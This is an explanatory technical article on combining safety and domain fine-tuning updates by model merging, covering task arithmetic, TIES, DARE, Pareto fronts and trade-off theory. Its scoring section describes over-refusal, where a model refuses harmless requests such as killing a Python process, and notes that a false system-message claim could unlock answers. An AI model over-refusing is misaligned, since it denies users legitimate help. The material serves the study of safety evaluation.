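# The trade-off between safety and domain competence when model weight updates are combined

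## Merging safety and domain updates into one model

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set most of these weights by pre-training the network on a very large body of text, then adjust them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Fine-tuning on worked solutions improves a model's mathematics, and fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals makes a model safer to release. Model merging is a way to get both effects in one model without training on both sets of examples together. It takes fine-tuned models that share a starting point and combines their weights arithmetically. The merged model is often worse at mathematics than the mathematics model, less safe than the safety model, or both. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable.

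### Weight updates and the reasons for merging them

The arithmetic begins with a subtraction. Write θ_base for the full list of weights before fine-tuning and θ_finetuned for the list afterwards. The weight update is then

τ = θ_finetuned − θ_base

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name "task vector" for the difference between a model's fine-tuned and base weights, τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base. It has one entry per weight, which is positive if fine-tuning raised that weight. Adding τ to θ_base gives the fine-tuned model. A safety update is the τ from refusal and harmlessness training, and a domain update is the τ from training in a skill such as mathematics, code or medicine. To isolate the effect of that training, θ_base has to be the model it started from. If a medical model was fine-tuned from a chat model that already refused harmful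 requests, subtracting the raw pre-trained weights would leave the chat model's safety training mixed into the "medical" update.

The entries in a weight update are usually tiny. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning rarely changed a weight by more than 0.002, whereas a long round of further pre-training changed weights by around 0.03.

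Developers often fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the base weights unchanged and learns an update ΔW = BA for each weight matrix W, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The product BA has rank at most r, so the update can change the matrix along at most r independent directions. To merge two LoRA updates, developers normally compute each product BA first and treat the result as an ordinary τ. Averaging the two B matrices and the two A matrices separately gives a different model, because multiplying the averages does not give the average of the two products.

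One alternative to merging is to train a single model on all the examples at once. Yadav, Tam and colleagues point out in *TIES-Merging* (2023) that this requires expensive training and simultaneous access to every task's data. Someone who downloads a public medical model rarely has the data behind it, but merging needs only the weights. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* (2026), Crisostomi notes that merging can run on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and estimates that it produced roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by Hugging Face. He adds that if fine-tuning has weakened some of a model's general ability, a developer can repair it by blending the earlier model back in. Large companies also use merging. Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) describes a weighted average of domain-expert models, with the averaging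 weights found by manual search.

It is not obvious that adding up weights should give a working network at all. Two networks trained from different random starting points can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and a position-by-position average then mixes unrelated units. A shared base removes most of this difficulty. According to the survey by Song and Zheng (2026), *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of one model keep their units in place and tend to stay in the same region of low loss, where "loss" is the error that training minimises. The survey gives a bound for the model halfway between two parents:

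loss(halfway model) ≤ average loss of the two parents + (L/8) · ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖²

Here L limits how sharply the loss can curve, and the last factor is the squared distance between the parents, so merging is less risky when the updates are small. But the bound compares the merged model's loss with the average of the parents' losses. If the parents are a mathematics model and a safety model with no special training in mathematics, the merged model can satisfy the bound even when its loss on mathematics is halfway between theirs, and so worse than the mathematics model's.

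### The common merging schemes

The simplest scheme is to average the weights of N models:

θ_merged = (θ_1 + … + θ_N) / N

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged models they had fine-tuned on the same task with different training settings. The average often outperformed the best single model and took no more compute to run than one model. Averaging a safety model with a mathematics model uses the same formula, but the two models were trained for different goals. In terms of updates, their average is θ_base + ½τ_safety + ½τ_domain, so each update is applied at half strength. A weighted average lets the shares differ, but they must still sum to one, so a larger share for safety means a smaller share for the domain skill.

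Task arithmetic, from Ilharco and colleagues' paper, drops that constraint:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ_1τ_1 + λ_2τ_2 + …

Each λ is a merge coefficient. Setting both coefficients to 1 adds both updates at full strength, and setting both to ½ averages them. Researchers usually choose the coefficients by trying several values on held-out data. A coefficient can also be negative. In an early safety experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting update from the original model. The share of outputs that a classifier marked as toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9.

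Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) follows an arc between two vectors, where averaging follows the straight line. For a mixing share α between 0 and 1,

SLERP(v_1, v_2; α) = [sin((1−α)Ω) / sin Ω] · v_1 + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] · v_2

where Ω is the angle between v_1 and v_2. The motive is length: a straight-line blend of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. How much this matters depends on what v_1 and v_2 stand for. If they are complete sets of weights, two fine-tuned copies of one base are almost parallel and SLERP barely differs from averaging. The implementation in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) switches to the straight line in that case. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) instead applies the formula to the updates, between which the angle can be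 wide. For two updates at a right angle and α = ½, both multipliers come to about 0.71, against 0.5 for the plain average. SLERP on two updates is thus task arithmetic with coefficients that the angle determines, though many implementations compute the angle afresh for each layer.

TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", changes which entries of an update take part. Yadav and colleagues designed it against two kinds of interference. In the first, a weight matters to one model and hardly moved in the other, so that averaging dilutes the useful change. In the second, two updates push the same weight in opposite directions and partly cancel. The procedure has three steps:

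1. Trim: in each update, keep the entries of largest magnitude and set the rest to zero. The default recipe keeps 20%.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the surviving entries and take the sign of the sum.
3. Merge: for each weight, average only the entries that have the elected sign, leaving zeros out of the count.

The merge multiplies the result by a coefficient λ and adds it to the base weights. In an example with two updates of four entries each, trimming keeps the three largest entries in each update.

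| Weight | Safety update | Domain update | After trimming | Elected sign | TIES | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.4 | + | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.6 and 0.9 | + | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0 and −0.7 | − | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 and 0 | + | 0.5 | 0.15 |

TIES keeps the changes to weights 3 and 4 at full strength, whereas averaging would have shrunk them. The drawback appears at weight 2, which safety training lowered by 0.6 but the merged model raises by 0.9, because the domain update is larger there. When two updates change a weight in opposite directions, TIES keeps only the larger change, so if the safety update's entries were small, TIES would discard them at most of the weights where the updates conflict.

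DARE ("drop and rescale") sets each entry of an update to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1−p). With p = 0.9, about nine entries in ten become zero and the rest grow tenfold. The expected value of an entry δ stays the same, since (1−p) · δ/(1−p) = δ, and so does the expected output of a linear layer, which is a weighted sum of such entries. This argument covers only the average output of one linear layer at a time, not the variance, which grows with p. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of a fine-tuning update with little effect on test scores, but without rescaling, dropping only 30 or 40% did noticeable harm. The method failed on the larger updates from continued pre-training.

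DARE prepares updates for merging, and another method, such as task arithmetic or TIES, then combines them. DARE is appealing because it reduces the overlap between updates. If two updates each keep a random tenth of their entries, both change only about one weight in a hundred. However, less overlap does not guarantee less interference in the model's behaviour, because different weights still act together in the same computation.

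Schemes with similar names can use different formulas. *SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues, 2026) uses a "TIES-style" rule that compares the signs of the complete weights, whereas the original TIES compares the signs of the updates. A small update seldom flips the sign of a weight, so the two rules will often identify different conflicts. Merging models pair by pair with SLERP or TIES can also give different results in different orders, whereas a weighted average of three models is the same in any order if the final shares are the same. Bolton and colleagues found that no scheme was best across all 240 of their pairwise merges.

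### Scoring safety and competence

The standard safety score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer, so a lower score is safer. A tester gives the model a fixed list of such requests, often reworded to get around refusal training, and a person or, more commonly, another model judges each reply. If 30 of 200 requests draw a harmful answer, the ASR is 15%.

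A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. Testers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The most informative test requests are harmless but sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Raising the merge coefficient of a safety update may lower the ASR simply because the model refuses more requests of all kinds. Over-refusal would then rise, which the ASR alone would not show.

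The test of competence depends on the skill. GSM8K contains school-level math word problems, and a model scores a point when its final number matches the reference answer exactly. Code tests such as HumanEval and MBPP run the model's program against a set of checks. The usual metric is pass@1, the probability that the model's first attempt passes all of them. For medicine or law, the common test is a multiple-choice exam, scored by the share of correct answers. With four options per question, guessing scores about 25%, so 40% on such an exam is much less impressive than 40% on GSM8K.

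A merged model's score means little without its parents' scores. Ilharco and colleagues divide the merged model's accuracy on each task by that of the model fine-tuned for it, so the fine-tuned model always scores 1. Bolton and colleagues add a second baseline, the parent that was not trained on the task. If the mathematics parent solves 70% of GSM8K and the safety parent solves 30%, a merged model that solves 50% has kept half of the gain from mathematics training. The same calculation works for safety with the parents' roles swapped.

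### Comparing merged models on two scores

Each setting of the merge coefficients produces one model, with one safety score and one competence score. The scores from all the settings form a trade-off surface. Researchers compare points on this surface using three ideas from multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with several goals. Comparisons are easier when a higher score is always better, so safety can be scored, for example, as 100 minus the attack success rate (ASR).

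One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Model A, which scores 90 on safety and 60 on mathematics, dominates model B, which scores 85 and 60. Model C scores 70 and 75, so neither A nor C dominates the other.

The Pareto front is the set of scores of undominated models. *Pareto Merging* (Chen and Kwok, 2024) calls the models themselves the "Pareto set". If a model D with safety 60 and mathematics 70 is added to the three above, C dominates D, A dominates B, and the front consists of the scores of A and C. Moving along a front always raises one score and lowers the other. A front drawn from merged models is only the reachable front of the scheme that produced them, and it may lie below the front for all possible weights.

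Hypervolume summarizes a set of results as the area of score space that they dominate, measured from a chosen reference point. From the point (0, 0), A covers a rectangle of 90 × 60 = 5,400 and C covers one of 70 × 75 = 5,250. The rectangles overlap in 70 × 60 = 4,200, so the hypervolume is 5,400 + 5,250 − 4,200 = 6,450. B and D add nothing, because their rectangles lie inside the area that A and C already cover. With over-refusal as a third score, the area becomes a volume. *From Parameter to Representation* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses hypervolume to compare merging methods, after dividing each accuracy by the specialist's so that an easy task does not outweigh a hard one.

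### Two explanations of the loss

A merged model may be less safe than its safety parent and less skilled than its domain parent because the goals conflict in the weights themselves: some weights would need one value for safe behaviour and another for the skill, so every setting gives something up. Another possible explanation is that the loss comes from how developers produce and combine the updates, since they train each parent without regard to the other and then add the results together with a crude formula. In support of this view, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Merge and Guide* that merging language models tuned separately for each goal does not give the best attainable compromise. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to a linear distortion of the merged model's internal representations, which a single matrix can largely correct, although their evidence comes from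 image classifiers and not from safety training. Song and Zheng list as an open problem when interference between updates is fundamental and when it is merely technical. A third possibility is that the conflict is real but confined to some parts of some models, such as a few layers in one model family. If so, a developer could treat those layers with special care and merge the rest freely, but a result from one model would be a poor guide to the next.

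## What it means for two goals to conflict in weight space

Researchers use "conflict" for three different claims about a safety loss and a domain loss, one of which concerns gradients. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way.

- Local conflict: at one particular setting of the weights, the two gradients point against each other, so the step that lowers one loss fastest raises the other.
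- Global conflict: no setting of the weights, out of all possible settings, gives both losses their lowest values.
- Conflict within a scheme: among the models that one merging scheme can produce, no single model has both the lowest safety loss and the lowest domain loss.

A compromise is unavoidable only if the conflict is global. Researchers detect local conflict by measuring gradients, and conflict within a merging scheme by plotting the scores of merged models. Neither method establishes whether the conflict is global, as a model with just two weights is enough to show.

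### An example with two weights

Call the weights x and y, and let the losses be

safety loss S = ½[10(x − 1)² + y²]

domain loss D = ½[x² + 10(y − 1)²]

The safety loss depends strongly on x, which is best at 1, and weakly on y, which is best at 0. The domain loss is the same with x and y swapped. The base model is at (0, 0). Safety training alone moves it to (1, 0) and domain training alone moves it to (0, 1), so these are also the safety and domain updates. Any merge combines the two trained models, here called specialists.

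| Model | Weights | Safety loss | Domain loss | Angle between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 90° |
| Safety specialist | (1, 0) | 0 | 5.5 | undefined (one gradient is zero) |
| Domain specialist | (0, 1) | 5.5 | 0 | undefined (one gradient is zero) |
| Average of the specialists | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.375 | 1.375 | 101° |
| Base plus both updates | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90° |
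| Best equal-weight compromise | (0.909, 0.909) | 0.4545 | 0.4545 | 180° |

The last row shows the point where S + D is smallest, x = y = 10/11. No setting of the weights brings both losses below 0.4545, so about a third of the averaged model's loss of 1.375 comes from the conflict between the two goals. The other two thirds, about 0.92, come from averaging, which applies each update at half strength although keeping each loss low requires nearly all of its own update. Adding the updates at full strength removes almost all of this excess. It slightly overshoots the best point, which leaves each loss about 0.05 higher than it is there.

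The real part of the conflict comes entirely from the weak terms, y² in the safety loss and x² in the domain loss. Without them, the losses are S = 5(x − 1)² and D = 5(y − 1)², and the weights (1, 1) bring both to zero, so the goals no longer conflict globally. Averaging the specialists still gives a loss of 1.25 on each goal, close to the 1.375 it gives with the weak terms. A developer who tried only averaging would therefore see little difference between the two cases, although a third of the loss is unavoidable with the weak terms and all of it is avoidable without them.

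With the weak terms deleted, the safety specialist at (1, 0) is no longer Pareto-optimal. Its domain loss is now 5, while (1, 1) is just as safe and has a domain loss of zero, so (1, 1) dominates it. In *Towards Efficient Pareto Set Approximation via Weight-Ensembling Mixture of Experts*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2024) treat each specialist as Pareto-optimal, with all the preference on its own task. That is correct when each loss has a single lowest point, but when a loss is flat in some directions, training on it alone can stop at a model that is needlessly bad at the other goal.

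### Why none of the claims implies another

Even in the version without weak terms, the two goals conflict within a scheme but not globally. On the line between the specialists, the safety loss is lowest at one end and the domain loss at the other, while the point that is best for both lies off the line. The goals don't conflict locally anywhere either, because their gradients in this version are at right angles wherever neither is zero.

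Conversely, a merging scheme can have no trade-off even when the goals conflict. With the weak terms restored, adding both updates with one shared merge coefficient λ produces the models (λ, λ). By symmetry, both losses equal ½[10(λ − 1)² + λ²], which is lowest at λ = 10/11. As λ increases from zero, both losses fall together until that point and then rise together. There is no trade-off within this scheme, and its reachable front is a single point. The two goals still conflict globally, and their gradients even conflict locally at some of these models, such as (0.5, 0.5).

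Two goals can also conflict globally when their gradients at the base do not conflict. There the safety gradient is (−10, 0) and the domain gradient is (0, −10). These are at right angles, so a very small step of safety training barely changes the domain loss. *PiKE* (2025) reports that in large-scale language-model training the gradients of different tasks rarely conflict, and are mostly aligned or close to a right angle. Even if safety and domain gradients behave the same way, the two goals could still conflict globally.

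Finally, gradients can conflict locally even when one model is perfect for both goals. Suppose S = 5(x − 1)² and D = 5(x + y + 1)². At the base, the gradients are (−10, 0) and (10, 10), which are 135° apart, so safety training would raise x and domain training would lower it. But both losses are zero at (1, −2). The domain loss depends only on x + y, so lowering y can make up for raising x.

### The best compromises between two quadratic losses

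The same reasoning works for any number of weights if the losses are quadratic. Let a and b be the weights of the safety and domain specialists, and write

S(θ) = ½(θ − a)ᵀA(θ − a)

D(θ) = ½(θ − b)ᵀB(θ − b)

The matrices A and B hold the second derivatives, or curvature, of each loss: they determine how fast it rises as the weights move away from its specialist in each direction. Assume that both losses rise in every direction. To find the best compromise for a given preference, choose a share w between 0 and 1 for safety and minimise wS + (1 − w)D. At the minimum the gradient of this sum is zero:

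wA(θ − a) + (1 − w)B(θ − b) = 0

Collecting the terms in θ gives

θ(w) = (wA + (1 − w)B)⁻¹(wAa + (1 − w)Bb)

As w runs from 0 to 1, θ(w) traces a curve from the domain specialist to the safety specialist. *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (Toure, Auger and colleagues, 2018) proves that this curve is the entire Pareto set for two such losses. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to any number of losses. The proofs rely on strictly convex (bowl-shaped) losses; for other losses, a weighted sum can miss part of the Pareto front.

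The formula is a kind of average in which each specialist counts most in the directions where its own loss is steep. In the two-weight example,

x = 10w/(1 + 9w) and y = 10(1 − w)/(10 − 9w)

With equal preference, x is 10/11 of the way to the safety specialist's value and y is 10/11 of the way to the domain specialist's. A plain weighted average must use the same share for both weights. Fisher-weighted merging, which Crisostomi describes, comes closer to the formula by estimating a separate curvature for each weight.

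A weighted average is optimal in one important case. If the curvatures are proportional, so that A = κB for some positive number κ, the matrices cancel and

θ(w) = (wκa + (1 − w)b)/(wκ + 1 − w)

This point lies on the straight line between the specialists, and changing w moves it along the whole line, so averaging with different shares reaches every best compromise. *Challenges of Convex Quadratic Bi-objective Benchmark Problems* (Glasmachers, 2018) gives a weaker sufficient condition: A(b − a) and B(b − a) point in the same direction. The curvatures then need to match only along the line joining the specialists. In the example, these two vectors are (−10, 1) and (−1, 10), which are far from parallel, and the Pareto set bends away from the line towards (1, 1).

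We can't tell from scores along the line which case applies. In the example, we can replace both losses with equally curved ones, S = 2.75[(x − 1)² + y²] and D = 2.75[x² + (y − 1)²], without changing the specialists' scores of 0 and 5.5 or the scores of any weighted average of them, including 1.375 on each loss at the midpoint. But the curvatures are now proportional, so no weights can do better than 1.375 with equal preference. None of the midpoint's loss is avoidable, whereas two thirds of it was in the original example. We can distinguish the two cases by adding the updates at full strength, which gives 0.5 on each loss in the original example and 2.75 in this one.

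Toure and colleagues also proved that the front for two quadratic losses is bowed, with a vertical tangent at one specialist and a horizontal tangent at the other. Near the safety specialist, the skill can therefore improve a lot with very little loss of safety. At w = 0.9 in the original example, the domain loss falls from 5.5 to 1.61 while the safety loss rises only from 0 to 0.14. The weighted average with the same safety loss has a domain loss of 3.89.

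However, the shape of a front depends on the units used to measure the losses. Toure and colleagues show that replacing a loss with any strictly increasing function of it leaves the Pareto set unchanged, because the models keep the same ranking, but it can change the shape of the front. In the equal-curvature case, taking the square root of both losses turns the bowed front into a straight line. Testers plot attack success rates and test accuracies rather than quadratic losses, so the bend in such a plot is weak evidence about how severe a conflict is.

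The quadratic approximation is also only local. As Glasmachers notes, any smooth function looks quadratic close to a minimum. For a pair of language models, the approximation has to hold for each loss all the way from one specialist to the other, which is more plausible when the updates are small.

### The full front and the reachable front

Task arithmetic with two separate coefficients can reach every point in the two-weight example, because the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the whole plane, so its reachable front is the full front. This happens because the example has as many updates as weights. In a language model, two updates span only a plane within a far larger space. Tang and colleagues note this limitation in their own method, which searches only the span of the updates around the pre-trained weights.

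A third weight z shows the difference. Suppose both losses gain the term 5(z − 1)², so that both kinds of training raise z from 0 to 1. The best value of z is then the same for both goals. The updates become (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and task arithmetic can produce only models of the form (λ_1, λ_2, λ_1 + λ_2).

| Model | Weights | Loss on each goal |
|---|---|---|
| Base plus both updates | (1, 1, 2) | 5.5 |
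| Average of the specialists | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 1.375 |
| Best task arithmetic with equal preference | (0.588, 0.588, 1.176) | 1.176 |
| Best of all weights with equal preference | (0.909, 0.909, 1) | 0.4545 |

Adding the updates was nearly ideal before but is now the worst choice in the table, because it applies the shared change to z twice. Averaging gets z right but makes the other two weights too small. Even the best coefficients leave a loss of 1.176, more than twice the loss achievable on the full front. A thorough search over the coefficients would find a real trade-off curve, but much of the loss along it would come from restricting the search to two coefficients.

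Auger and colleagues prove that when the losses are quadratic and the allowed weights form a closed convex set, each best compromise within the set is the allowed point closest to some best compromise among all weights. A closed convex set includes its boundary and every straight line between two of its members. The matrix wA + (1 − w)B defines the distance for the preference w, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the losses are steep. In the three-weight example, the closest allowed point to (0.909, 0.909, 1) is (0.588, 0.588, 1.176), as in the table. The line between two specialists and the span of their updates are both convex, so the theorem covers weighted averaging and task arithmetic with unrestricted coefficients. It does not cover TIES with several trimming levels, because the models TIES produces generally do not form a convex set.

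More coefficients bring the reachable front closer to the full one. If z belonged to a different layer from x and y, a developer could use coefficients of 0.909 in one layer and 0.5 in the other and reach the best point exactly. Tang and colleagues set separate coefficients for each module that their method controls. They also prove that the gap between the two fronts is at most a constant times the distance between the corresponding weights. This bound guarantees a small gap only if that distance is small, which the theorem does not establish.

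### Opposed gradients at the best compromise

A further complication is that the best compromise between the two goals also shows local conflict. A Pareto-optimal point satisfies wA(θ − a) + (1 − w)B(θ − b) = 0, where A(θ − a) is the gradient of the safety loss and B(θ − b) is the gradient of the domain loss. For w strictly between 0 and 1, the two gradients can cancel only if they point in exactly opposite directions or are both zero. Glasmachers gives this cancellation as a necessary condition for optimality with smooth losses in general. If the angle between two nonzero gradients is less than 180°, some direction lowers both losses, so the point is not Pareto-optimal.

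In the two-weight example, the gradients are at right angles at the base and exactly opposed at the end point (0.909, 0.909), where they are (−0.909, 0.909) and (0.909, −0.909). Successful joint training therefore moves from a point with no local conflict to one where the conflict, measured by angle, is at its maximum. A researcher who finds opposed gradients late in training may have a model that joint training can no longer improve.

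The angle also does not measure how much the conflict raises the losses. If the weak terms in the example have a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 1, the best equal-weight loss falls from 0.4545 to about 0.005, but the gradients at that point are still exactly opposed. With the original coefficient of 1, the angle at the average of the specialists is only 101°, even though each loss could fall by two thirds. The losses of a real network are not bowl-shaped, so opposed gradients can also occur at poor models where no small step improves both losses.

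Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the angle between them exceeds 90° (a negative cosine). They write that such gradients are "not detrimental on their own", because following the average gradient still lowers the combined loss. They hypothesize that conflict causes harm when two other conditions also hold. One gradient must be much larger than the other, so that it dominates the average, and the curvature must be high, so that a step lowers the dominant task's loss less, and raises the other task's loss more, than expected from the gradients alone. The hypothesis concerns slow or failed training and leaves open whether a good compromise between the tasks exists.

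Experiments on image tasks by Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, also suggest that counting local conflicts predicts results poorly. Conflicting gradients arose naturally during joint training, and their behaviour varied with the layer and the learning rate but hardly with model size. Yet larger models tended to benefit more from joint training, relative to models of the same size trained on one dataset, and some pairs of tasks went from a loss to a gain as the model grew. The amount of gradient conflict cannot explain that change if it stayed nearly the same.

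### Merging as a step of joint training

Gradients describe training, whereas merging combines models after training has ended. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, connect the two. Suppose that a developer fine-tunes the base model on one task with a single step of full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient on all the training examples at once. With learning rate η, the update is

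τ = −η∇L(θ_base)

Adding the updates for two tasks with merge coefficient α then gives

θ_base + α(τ_1 + τ_2) = θ_base − αη[∇L_1(θ_base) + ∇L_2(θ_base)]

The right-hand side is one step of joint training on the sum of the two losses, with learning rate αη. After one such step, task arithmetic and joint training produce exactly the same model, and the merge coefficient acts as a learning rate.

The two-weight example fits this description. With η = 0.1, one step from the base on the safety loss gives one specialist, at (1, 0), and one step on the domain loss gives the other, at (0, 1). Adding their updates is equivalent to one joint step with learning rate 0.1, and averaging them is equivalent to one with learning rate 0.05. A second step changes neither specialist, because each is already at the minimum of its own loss, so adding their updates still gives (1, 1). Joint training instead moves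 from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9), then to (0.91, 0.91), and converges to (10/11, 10/11).

For these losses, the gap after two steps has a simple form:

gap = η(Aτ_domain + Bτ_safety)

Here the updates are those from the first step. The term Aτ_domain is how much the domain update changes the safety gradient, an effect that is absent from safety training alone. In the example, the gap is (0.1, 0.1) and comes entirely from the weak terms. Without them, the domain update would not change the safety gradient, the gap would be zero, and adding the updates would be as good as joint training.

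Zhou and colleagues show that for longer training of a general network, the gap is of order η², plus terms of order η³. Its main part is the curvature of each task's loss multiplied by the accumulated difference between the joint gradient and that task's own gradient. They also derive an upper limit on its size for feed-forward classifiers with bounded weights and inputs. This limit grows roughly with the square of the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and with the product of the largest curvature and the largest gradient. Merging should therefore approximate joint training best when fine-tuning is short and changes the weights little.

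The theorem assumes full-batch gradient descent, in which one epoch is one step. Developers normally fine-tune language models in many steps per epoch, each on a small batch of examples, with an optimizer such as Adam that adapts the step size for each weight. Crisostomi, a co-author of the paper, writes in his thesis that extending the proof to such methods remains open, because noise, momentum and adaptive steps break the cancellations the proof depends on. The bound on the gap also does not cover transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

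The evidence that the result holds in practice comes from vision models. Zhou and colleagues found that merging models fine-tuned for one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained models on seven image-classification benchmarks. The first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient length, though less clearly on two of the datasets. In Crisostomi's thesis, the cosine similarity between the whole update and the first-epoch update was above 0.8 after two epochs and stayed above 0.6 through epoch 10 on every task. A cosine of 0.6 is an angle of 53°, so the first epoch sets the general direction, but later training can still turn the update considerably. None of these benchmarks involves refusal training or text generation.

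If a merge is one large step of joint training, several smaller steps should do better. *ATM* (Zhou, Solombrino et al., 2024) tested this by alternating between fine-tuning and merging, with each merged model serving as the base for the next round. With a total of ten epochs per image task, ten rounds of one epoch each reached an average accuracy of 88%, about 16 points more than a single merge after ten epochs. Thirty rounds reached 90%, compared with 94% for separate models fine-tuned on each task. For these tasks, most of the loss from merging once was avoidable. However, each round needs the training data for every task, which removes one of the main reasons to merge finished models.

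Joint training does not remove a global conflict. In the two-weight example, it ends at a loss of 0.4545 on each goal, which is the part of the original 1.375 caused by the global conflict. This makes a jointly trained model a useful comparison for a merged one. If the jointly trained model is better on both safety and competence, at least the difference between the two models' losses was avoidable. If it is no better, the conflict may be real, or joint training may not have reached the full Pareto front.

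## The case that safety and competence really conflict

The simplest argument for a real conflict concerns a single prompt. Suppose that a chemistry dataset contains a full answer to a question about making a toxic compound, and that a safety dataset pairs the same question with a refusal. The probabilities that a model gives to all possible replies add up to one, so if it refuses with probability r, it answers with probability at most 1 − r. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target reply. On this prompt, therefore,

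safety loss ≥ −log r

domain loss ≥ −log(1 − r)

With r = 0.5, neither loss can be below 0.69. With r = 0.99, the safety loss can be as low as 0.01, but the domain loss is at least 4.6. These limits hold for all weights and network sizes, so no training method or merging scheme can remove the conflict between the two goals. The same conflict arises if a clinical dataset answers a medical question about lethal doses and a safety policy forbids the answer.

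The argument does not show that the conflict is large. If 2% of the questions in a chemistry exam also count as harmful requests, a model that refuses exactly those and otherwise matches the chemistry model loses at most two points. If a merged model loses 15 points on the same exam, at least 13 of them have another cause. Under this argument, scores in school mathematics should not fall, because no sensible safety policy forbids answering a GSM8K problem.

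Developers can also shrink the set of contested prompts. A system message, which the operator of a service adds before the user's question, can state that the users are toxicologists. This changes the full prompt, so the model can answer a question from them that it would refuse from the public. But anyone who can write the system message can falsely make the same claim.

### Skills that depend on dangerous knowledge

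A skill and a safety policy may also be hard to separate when they apply to different prompts. Young (2026) argues in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* that advanced chemistry and the synthesis of dangerous compounds require the same knowledge. Likewise, persuasive and manipulative writing both depend on working out what the reader believes and what objections they will raise.

Young's theory concerns a model's activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. It assumes that safety increases along one direction in this space and a skill along another, with an angle α between them. If training can shift the activations by a distance of at most B, the largest safety gain ΔS for a given change in skill ΔC is

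ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

If skill must stay the same, the safety gain can still reach B sin α. When α is 60°, that is 87% of the gain available when skill doesn't matter, so moderate overlap reduces the gain only a little.

Young defines the "tax rate" as cos²α and splits it into two parts. The first reflects a real connection in the training data between safety and the skill, and it persists at any model size. The second arises because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features cannot all lie at right angles. If m unrelated skills have random directions in d dimensions, this second part averages m/d, or about 2.4% for 100 skills and 4,096 dimensions. Young therefore predicts that the tax on arithmetic and translation will shrink as models grow, while the tax on chemistry and persuasive writing will level off. Young does not test these predictions,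 and the theory covers only small changes and average behaviour, not resistance to deliberate attacks.

Another problem with the tax rate is that squaring the cosine removes its sign. At α = 0, the formula becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, yet Young describes this as the case where any safety gain reduces capability. The real worst case is α = 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC. The tax rate is 1 in both cases, so a high rate does not by itself indicate a conflict.

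### Bounds on the cost of safe fine-tuning

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, develop the argument about shared prompts into a theory. They analyse two strategies for adding a skill to a model that is already safe. The first is weighted-sum training, which minimises

domain loss + λ · (loss on substitute safety data)

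The safety data substitutes for the original data, which is often unavailable. The second strategy uses no safety data and instead keeps the weights within a distance ε of the safe model's weights. For both strategies, Chen and colleagues bound how far the safety loss and the domain loss each exceed their lowest possible values.

For weighted-sum training, they assume that log-probabilities are bounded and that the model can reproduce the target replies in each dataset. The safety gap is then at most of the order of 1/λ, plus terms for the mismatch between the substitute and original data, in both prompts and replies. The bound on the domain gap is

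domain gap ≤ λ · Σ p(x) · KL(safety replies to x ‖ domain replies to x)

The sum is over prompts that appear in both datasets, which Chen and colleagues call the context overlap. p(x) is the frequency of prompt x in the substitute safety data, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. For example, if shared prompts make up 2% of the safety data, the divergence on each is 3, and λ is 0.5, then the domain gap is at most 0.03. A larger λ strengthens the safety guarantee but weakens the domain guarantee.

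These are all upper bounds, despite the word "fundamental" in the title. They limit how bad the trade-off can be but do not prove that one must exist. If the datasets share no prompts, the sum is empty and the domain gap is zero for every λ. The theorem therefore predicts no loss of mathematical competence in a model that learns both refusals and school mathematics.

The proof behind that prediction compares the trained model with an ideal model that gives the domain replies to all domain prompts and the safety replies to all others. It makes the strong assumption that some setting of the weights produces this ideal model. This assumption rules out the possibility that two skills interfere because they use the same weights, which is the main worry in model merging.

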